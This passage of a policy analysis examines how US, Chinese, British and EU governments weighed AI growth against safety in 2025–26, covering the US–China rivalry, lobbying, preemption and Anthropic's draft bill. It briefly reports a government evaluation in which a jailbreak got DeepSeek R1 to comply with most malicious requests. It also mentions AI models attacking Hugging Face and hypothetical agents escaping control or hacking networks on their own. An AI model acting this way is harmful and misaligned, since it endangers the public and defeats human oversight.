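A wish for growth is the explanation that best fits all three places, but it is also the easiest to accept too quickly. Saying that governments turned from safety to growth because they cared more about growth nearly restates the fact. The wish for growth explains the turn only if it came first. That order is clearest in Britain, where the new government set its growth goal and commissioned the plan months before the rest of the world turned. In Washington, the change of president probably mattered more. Governments most likely adopted similar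 policies for somewhat different reasons.

### Whether growth crowds out safety

Attention to growth and attention to safety did not drive each other out. Governments made large commitments to growth in 2025, still became alarmed about safety in 2026, and kept pursuing growth afterwards. In Britain, one progress report announced up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies and also described AISI's £240 million. Burnham's government set up a taskforce to boost growth with AI, and later a Cabinet committee to deal with both opportunities and safety. The EU finished loosening the AI Act less than three months after the Mythos announcement, and by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The title of Trump's 2 June order included both innovation and security.

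These events fit the view that attention to both AI's risks and its economic promise rises when officials come to believe AI is powerful, though that belief alone doesn't seem to determine how much attention each receives. A government that expects little from AI has no reason to fear it or to build gigafactories for it. Yet interest in severe risks fell in 2025, even though Clifford thought experts on balance expected rapid progress to continue and the European Commission was planning for AI that could match people. Recent events and the interests of whoever is in charge also seem to affect how much of the attention goes to danger.

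Growth and safety compete for limited space in summit statements and for leaders' limited time. They compete less for money, at least in Britain, where a government focused on growth still paid for a large testing institute. Whittlestone recommends looking for policies that serve both aims. Her examples include using AI to develop vaccines, which might protect people against engineered pathogens, and building governments' ability to monitor AI, which would also help them spot commercial uses.

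The year 2026 is an imperfect test of whether the promise of growth distracts governments from the risks of AI, because Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face were strong shocks that might have drawn their attention anyway. Without that promise, governments might have paid even more attention to the danger. The promise probably affected what they were willing to do more than how much attention they paid. Trump kept his testing scheme voluntary, and Burnham announced no power to compel companies.

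## Rivalry between the United States and China

All three growth plans of 2025 described a race, and the White House saw China as the competitor. Rivalry readily draws officials' attention to AI because nobody needs technical knowledge to worry about losing to another country. It also changes what officials pay attention to, since those who think of AI as a race tend to ask who is ahead before they ask what could go wrong.

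### The race argument in Washington

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked President Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to The Straits Times. He was concerned instead that the United States would be in a very bad position if it failed to "win AI". He put the US lead over China at about a year.

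Members of Congress have warned about losing the lead in AI to China for a decade. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* describes a hearing in the autumn of 2016 at which Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, warned against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia. By January 2026, most members who spoke about AI brought up China, and Representative Blake Moore, also a Republican, worried that they "just keep saying it" without having a strategy.

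American politicians cite the AI race with China to justify a wide range of policies. Republicans have cited it in favour of lighter regulation, faster building permits, environmental waivers for mineral refineries and more coal power for data centres. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it when he accused the Trump administration of giving away America's advantage by letting China buy some AI chips. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real, but that people use the story of a race to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits, such as overriding state AI laws.

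People who cite the rivalry as a reason against safety rules assume that the leader in AI will gain lasting power, that the American lead is small enough to lose, and that rules would cause enough delay to lose it. The delay depends on the rule. A duty to report accidents takes a few employees' time, which is far less of a setback than a six-month pause. If Trump's estimate of a year's lead is right, there would also be room for some delay. Supporters of the argument can reply that the estimate may be wrong, or that even a short lead would be decisive if AI could improve itself, though if AI is about to become that powerful, there is also more reason for caution.

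Some officials who believe the United States is in an AI race with China also take the technology's dangers seriously. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026), but he had also summoned the banks over Mythos and championed the executive order on testing.

### What Washington took from DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that solved math and programming problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download it for free. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

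Much of the shock came from a figure that people misread. In its technical report on V3, the model it built R1 on, DeepSeek estimated the cost of training at about $5.6 million by multiplying some 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators nevertheless compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending on whole data centres.

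Trump called the release of DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and added that cheaper AI would be good. R1 alarmed officials because they took it as a sign that a rival had nearly caught up.

Officials and experts disagreed about the export controls that the United States had imposed on advanced AI chips in October 2022. Some thought DeepSeek had proved the controls useless. Others pointed out that it had trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the original rules and could sell to China until the government tightened them a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

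The United States then tightened its chip export controls and later loosened them. In April 2025, after members of Congress cited DeepSeek in calling for tighter controls, the administration required a licence for the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could still buy. By June, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a shortage of H20s was expected to slow the adoption of DeepSeek's next model, and a State Department official had accused the company of trying to evade the controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia. That summer the administration agreed to license H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

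Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for technology policy, described the disagreement behind these reversals to Roll Call. One group wants to stop China from developing the technology, and another wants China to depend on American products. Both groups want the United States to win, so DeepSeek's success could not resolve their disagreement.

DeepSeek gave supporters of data centres a new argument, but it did not start the building boom. Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure, the day after DeepSeek released R1 and six days before the market fell. The White House made faster construction one of the main parts of its July plan, even though a cheap Chinese model might have been a reason to build less.

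Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety the day DeepSeek released R1, before officials could have absorbed the news, so the release cannot have prompted the decision. DeepSeek had more effect on which dangers officials studied. Texas, New York and Virginia banned its app from government devices, mostly for fear that data would reach the Chinese state. In June 2025, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models.

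That September, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Using a common jailbreak, its testers got the updated R1 to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they chose. This is a useful safety finding that the government might never have looked for without the rivalry. CAISI also scored the models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is relevant to propaganda but has little to do with severe harm.

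### How Chinese officials came to worry about frontier AI

Competition with the United States accounts for only some of the reasons China's leaders worry about AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a document that calls for AI *anquan* may be about keeping a model under human control, protecting a network from hackers or preventing political dissent, and it is often about all three.

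Control of information was the first of these concerns to produce binding rules for generative AI. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that might influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. But the agencies softened their April draft, said that development and security deserved equal weight, and exempted models that a developer does not offer to the public. Some of the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and these rules would not have covered a Chinese equivalent.

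Scientists helped bring concern about frontier risks to China's leadership. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning of extreme risks from AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that such concerns had spread from China's leading scientists to its policy elite. That July, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a long decision mostly about economic reform.

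In September 2024, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The risks it listed included the misuse of AI to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the possibility that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

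The Chinese government's attention to frontier AI risks grew in 2024 and early 2025, while the US government's faded. If rivalry alone determined how much governments thought about safety, their attention would probably have risen or fallen together.

The Chinese government still puts far more effort into AI development than into safety. On the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang, and a month later he was among the business leaders invited to meet Xi Jinping. DeepSeek was also one of 17 Chinese companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, though this played little part in the American debate. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027, but it had no comparable numerical target for safety.

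Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points concern development, including infrastructure, data, adoption by industry and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, a system for testing models, different rules for different levels of risk, and shared information about threats. The plan gives the United Nations a central role, and Li also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Governments that endorse these proposals would not have to stop or delay any model.

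Sceptics can plausibly read the plan as a bid for influence among developing countries or as a way to argue against chip controls. Xi told Trump in September 2026 that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), and China, which cannot buy the best chips, has an obvious interest in that principle. But the Central Committee's decision and Xi's remarks to the Politburo were instructions to Chinese officials, who would gain little from a show of concern meant for foreigners. The larger doubt is whether China will act on its concern, since its regulators enforce binding rules on what a chatbot may say, while their frameworks on loss of control have mostly been guidance.

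### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Rivalry can also push governments to talk. An AI system that escaped human control could harm both countries, whichever one had built it. One country might also mistake an accident for an attack. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into Chinese networks on their own, for example, Beijing could reasonably suspect the US government, and a quick explanation from Washington would help. Rivals can exchange such information without trusting each other much, but if they agreed to slow AI development together, each would need to verify that the other had complied.

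Officials from the United States and China first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks under Trump started slowly. He and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

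In September the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted these talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quoted both leaders, with Xi speaking of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

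Both governments' accounts of the visit include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or before November, and an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the technology, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places the dialogue and the channel seventh of eight results, uses the term AI throughout, and mentions no agreement to change it.

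Bessent said on 10 November that the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

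### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the American and Chinese accounts differ on substance. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention joint guardrails. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The summary presents this as Xi's view, but it describes a plan for the wider relationship as agreed by both sides.

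Bessent reported a further agreement that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI. He told CNBC that "no major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how it would check that the other complied. For now it is safer to treat the agreement as an American official's account of a conversation.

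Even so, in eight weeks Trump had gone from leaving AI exactly where it was to worrying that it was too powerful. Fear of losing control is one likely reason, since he had spent the autumn hearing about the Hugging Face attack and the companies' warnings. KJZZ also connected the change to a series of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. He could have changed his position for either reason without giving up on the race. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he said "Whoever wins SI wins" in the same press conference. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead.

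Xi had other reasons to talk. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The restriction followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China, an accusation Beijing rejects. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* portrayed Xi's unusually warm welcome as an attempt to stop further controls. Talking about AI safety is an easy way to keep a relationship friendly, so the talks alone are not evidence of how worried either leader is.

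The United States and China also disagree about who should make the rules. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA, while China's plan relies on the United Nations. A private arrangement between the two presidents fits Trump's position better, though it would exclude every other country.

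### Does rivalry always weaken safety?

Rivalry has clearly weakened some safety measures. Early drafts of Trump's June 2026 order would have required companies to share their models with the government before release. The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, who has argued that almost any guardrail would help China overtake the United States, called Trump to stop a draft he found too restrictive. The order Trump eventually signed made compliance voluntary.

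But rivalry has also produced controls that the United States would probably not have adopted for the sake of safety. The export rules on chips are the largest of these and are binding. The short-lived AI Diffusion Framework would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers needed to copy them. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill requiring certain chips to have a way of verifying their location. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, described the bill as part of "winning the AI arms race". The export directive that shut down Anthropic's newest models in June was also based on fears about foreign military intelligence.

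By limiting access to chips and guarding models better, these measures make it harder for a hostile state to build or steal an AI system for cyberattacks or weapons. They offer much less protection against an American model that escapes from an American laboratory, and they may make Chinese developers more determined to build their own chips, as Trump has acknowledged. Rivalry therefore seems to lead governments to favour controls on foreigners over controls on their own companies.

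Some proposals address both competition with China and the risks of AI itself. A test of whether a model can hack a bank is useful against both Chinese hackers and runaway AI agents, which may be why policymakers kept testing but not broader regulation when they shifted their focus to economic growth. Bessent has helped draft plans for an independent body to vet models, while arguing that American laboratories must stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese ones.

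Rivalry can also draw the attention of politicians to AI safety when they would otherwise ignore it. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on how to beat China at AI. According to Transformer, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of their own AI systems. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe. Representative Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members.

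The chip-location bill could eventually serve that shared interest too. Its sponsors want to catch smugglers, but the same tracking could help verify an agreement to limit the training of very powerful models, since each government would need to know where the other's chips were. Both China and the United States would have to accept inspection of their own chips.

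## Industry lobbying

The argument that safety rules would help China has well-placed advocates. One of them is the venture capitalist David Sacks, who used it in his call to President Trump on 21 May. Trump put off signing the order on testing frontier models that day, but signed almost the same text twelve days later. AI companies and their allies can plainly get a president's attention, but it is harder to establish what they gain from it. Lobbying can have at least four effects:

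- It can put a subject on the agenda. Anthropic briefed US officials on Claude Mythos Preview before it announced the model.
- It can keep a subject off the agenda. This is the hardest effect to detect, since a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record.
- It can change the frame, for instance by presenting a state's safety law as a burden on growth.
- It can shape a rule after officials have decided to act.

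Only the first two change how much attention government gives to AI. A new frame can shift attention from danger to growth, and a change to a rule affects only what government does.

AI companies try to influence governments by hiring lobbyists, donating to campaigns, briefing officials in private and testifying at hearings. Industry has supplied 37% of the witnesses at hearings on AI in the current Congress. Companies also have expertise that governments lack. A company that knows its own model better than any regulator does, as Anthropic did with Mythos, has influence even when it isn't lobbying.

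### Counting lobbyists

The most quoted figures come from Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for Public Citizen, a US consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation. They searched the forms that lobbyists filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025, and counted everyone whose forms mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. The count rose 168%, from 1,332 people in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists that year.

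A single mention of AI in a year is enough for a lobbyist to be counted, so someone who spent 2025 on taxes and raised AI once counts as much as someone who spent the year fighting a bill on frontier models. The figure is therefore a better measure of how many lobbyists raised AI than of how much effort they put into it. The search also misses some lobbying, such as work on data centres that a lobbyist recorded as "energy infrastructure".

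Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. A person who lobbies on AI for five companies counts as one lobbyist but five pairings. The pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, an increase of 265%. The average AI lobbyist worked on the issue for about 1.3 clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025.

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings and for 91 of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91 lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit, which makes tax software, with 51. Walmart and Netflix were among the top 31, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. Many of these clients were presumably more concerned with how AI rules would affect shops, hospitals or films than with frontier AI safety, so the totals are a poor guide to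 who influences frontier AI safety policy.

The timing suggests that lobbyists followed government attention more than they created it. The number of lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose by two-thirds in 2023, when Congress was also calling many more witnesses on AI. The number lobbying on data centres grew fastest, from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, the year governments turned their attention to growth. A trade group launched in November 2025, with Meta, Google and ExxonMobil among its members, promised to "fortify our nation's security in the AI race against China". A count of lobbyists cannot show what Congress would have done without them, so it cannot establish Tanglis and O'Grady's conclusion that the surge in lobbyists has throttled federal regulation.

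### Whether ChatGPT made large companies more powerful

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) argue in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* that attention to AI itself strengthened large technology companies. They treat ChatGPT's release as a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in these companies, and explain this with Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics. Different groups usually dominate each stream. A poster on their research from the National University of Singapore lists academics and the media for problems, consultants and administrators for policies, and parties and legislators for politics. Large technology companies are active in all three. Khanal and colleagues add a technology stream, in which these companies have a near-monopoly because they own the digital infrastructure.

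On this account, ChatGPT made officials want to address generative AI, which meant dealing with the few companies that controlled it. A follow-up paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), describes companies that act across every stream and stage of policymaking, whereas an ordinary policy entrepreneur pushes a proposal through one opening.

The theory fits the spring of 2023 well, when both Rishi Sunak and Kamala Harris responded to the new technology by meeting the heads of the companies building it. But such meetings show that companies had access, not that they determined policy, and the same surge of attention also led to measures they had not asked for, including binding European rules. According to NUS, the researchers had expected more clashes between technology companies and governments than they found. Several occurred in 2026,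 including the export directive against Anthropic, the federal subpoenas and California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Companies that dominated every stage of policymaking should have been able to prevent at least some of these.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, were building general-purpose models and had argued against strict rules. In December, negotiators agreed to keep binding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful.

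National governments therefore brought the companies' position into the negotiations, but the companies did not get the exemption they wanted. Lobbying may have helped limit the heavier duties to a few models. Its effect is difficult to separate from that of the governments' own interest, since a president who wants a national AI champion already has reason to protect one.

A study by Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith of what companies and other organisations thought of the Act supports this reading. *The future of AI politics, policy, and business* (Best, Robles and Mallinson 2024) reports that businesses in the study were more critical than non-profit groups of rules that might hold back innovation, and that the size of this gap depended on the strength of their country's commercial AI sector. All sides accepted that some regulation was necessary. Best and colleagues conclude that governments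 with growing AI industries may face the most resistance to rules when they most need them. The study by Tallberg and colleagues covers opinions, though, so it doesn't show whether businesses influenced the Act.

### Attempts to override state laws

In the United States, technology companies have mostly wanted Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard, an approach known as preemption. They argue that companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses.

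CCIA has also made a budgetary case for overriding state laws. Its chief economist estimated that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

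The industry's record in legislatures is poor. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating new wording by November. That attempt did not produce a law either. In 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

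The White House was more receptive. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still lacked the national standard they wanted.

Colorado is the best evidence that the pressure worked. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But the pressure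 came from lawsuits, one of them by the federal government, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary lobbying. The original law also mostly covered uses of AI such as hiring and lending, and had little to do with frontier AI safety.

Preemption proposals in Congress have come to impose more obligations on the industry while overriding less state law. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, large frontier developers would have faced an independent audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, limited preemption to state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.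 In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive.

The industry and its allies have therefore kept preemption on the agenda for a year and a half without getting it into a statute. They are not solely responsible for keeping it there, since Trump had his own reasons to dislike state regulation.

### The June 2026 order: from 90 days to 30

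The testing order is the clearest case of an official text changing in the direction companies wanted. Under the draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May, developers could have volunteered their most powerful models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Companies had pushed for 14 days, according to press reports cited in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. If 14 days was the companies' real aim, they got about four-fifths of the reduction they sought.

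Accounts differ on who stopped the first signing. People cited by Semafor credited Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, and said the three had succeeded by appealing to sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office. Musk replied that he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which does not show whether the calls came before his decision. One of its sources explained the decision more simply, saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

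Sacks's part is better documented. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and had indicated he would not oppose it. He then warned Trump in a call that voluntary testing would work like a licence, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Sacks is an investor and a former official, so it is debatable whether his call was lobbying or advice. If Trump already disliked the order, Sacks may only have given him a reason to act on that dislike.

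Company executives also helped bring the order back. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, several of the largest AI firms told the administration that their models were becoming more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the proposal, and Trump approved it once he felt that enough of the industry supported a 30-day period.

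Politico called the shorter period the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR was less impressed. Its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the two texts and identifies only one other notable change, a larger role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, wrote that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

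Cooksey's view seems closer to the truth. Companies can decline to take part, so the cut from 90 days to 30 matters less than it would in a binding rule. Trump's wish for the industry's agreement probably matters more. If a president waits for companies to support a safety measure before he signs it, they have something close to a veto, whether or not they lobby for any particular change.

### Companies that ask for rules

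The industry had no single position on the order. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the May draft, which Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed. Semafor also reported that OpenAI was pushing for state regulation with the White House's approval, even though Trump had threatened states that regulated AI.

A company may ask for rules because it fears the technology, because it wants to avoid stricter rules, or because it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself. Its public statements rarely show which reason applies. A draft law is more informative because it has to specify who would gain power and who would lose it.

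Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). On 16 October Politico revealed that the company had been privately showing lawmakers a bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models* describe how it would work:

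1. Frontier developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.
2. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
3. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the most serious kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours.
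4. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
5. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the law would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

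Mother Jones objected that the threshold was very high. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had used almost the same numbers to define the risks that companies must plan for, which made them a demanding standard. Anthropic's threshold determined when the government could stop a model, and for that purpose the same number of deaths is a permissive standard.

The sharpest criticism came from people who want stronger safety rules. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of trying to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to override important state laws in return for transparency and little enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable". He thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, but weaker on emergency shutdowns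 and the power to write detailed rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that any override of state law should be "scalpel-like" and promised to revise that part of the bill, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would shut out newer rivals, but the bill offers only limited support for that claim. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill would apply to a developer of very large models only if it had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion. These thresholds would exempt small start-ups but not Anthropic.

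The bill would do more to protect Anthropic from the government. In June the commerce secretary forced two of the company's models offline with a letter, and under a law like this one he would probably have had to convince a judge. Bullock defended this by arguing that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked.

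### Rival money in the 2026 midterms

Companies and their executives also fought each other through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Leading the Future copied a crypto industry committee that spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024.

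Public First, which supports stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for its opponent, Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First drew its money from Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety, so much of the money on both sides came from people who build AI.

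Neither group's results prove much about whether money wins elections. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Both groups concentrated on party primaries. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

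Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which suggests that money spent to defeat a critic can also draw attention to his criticisms. Other politicians may instead have responded by avoiding the subject, which election results would not show.

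Voters cannot always tell who is paying. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. HR NEWS notes that the safety side also has a transparency problem.

### Testing the capture claim

Some critics believe that the industry already controls its regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defines regulatory capture as a process in which an industry comes to dominate the agencies or legislatures that oversee it. It quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought regulation was generally "designed and operated primarily" for the benefit of the regulated industry. AI seems a likely candidate for capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more about the technology than officials do. Birhane, Angius and colleagues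 (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, call the industry's power unprecedented and accuse governments of complicity.

A convincing case for capture would need evidence that officials had intended something else, that companies changed officials' minds, and that the public was worse off. Spending and access are not enough to establish it. Neither is a rule that companies like, because officials may have wanted the same rule for their own reasons. The June order meets the first two conditions, but only for one number in one clause. The struggle over state laws mostly does not meet them, because the industry kept losing votes.

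Companies might capture regulators, or gain control of them, by flooding them with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. US agencies must consider written public comments before they issue most rules, so Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They dropped very short comments and mass mailings, which left 2,664, and used a language model to extract the sources that each one cited.

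In comments of the same length, businesses cited significantly less research and law than universities, governments and civil society organisations did. This is good evidence against the flooding theory for public comments, and the researchers limit their conclusion to those comments. Counting citations also misses the information that gives frontier companies their advantage, such as how a developer's own unreleased model behaves. The developer has nothing to cite for this information and can share it at a private meeting that leaves no public comment.

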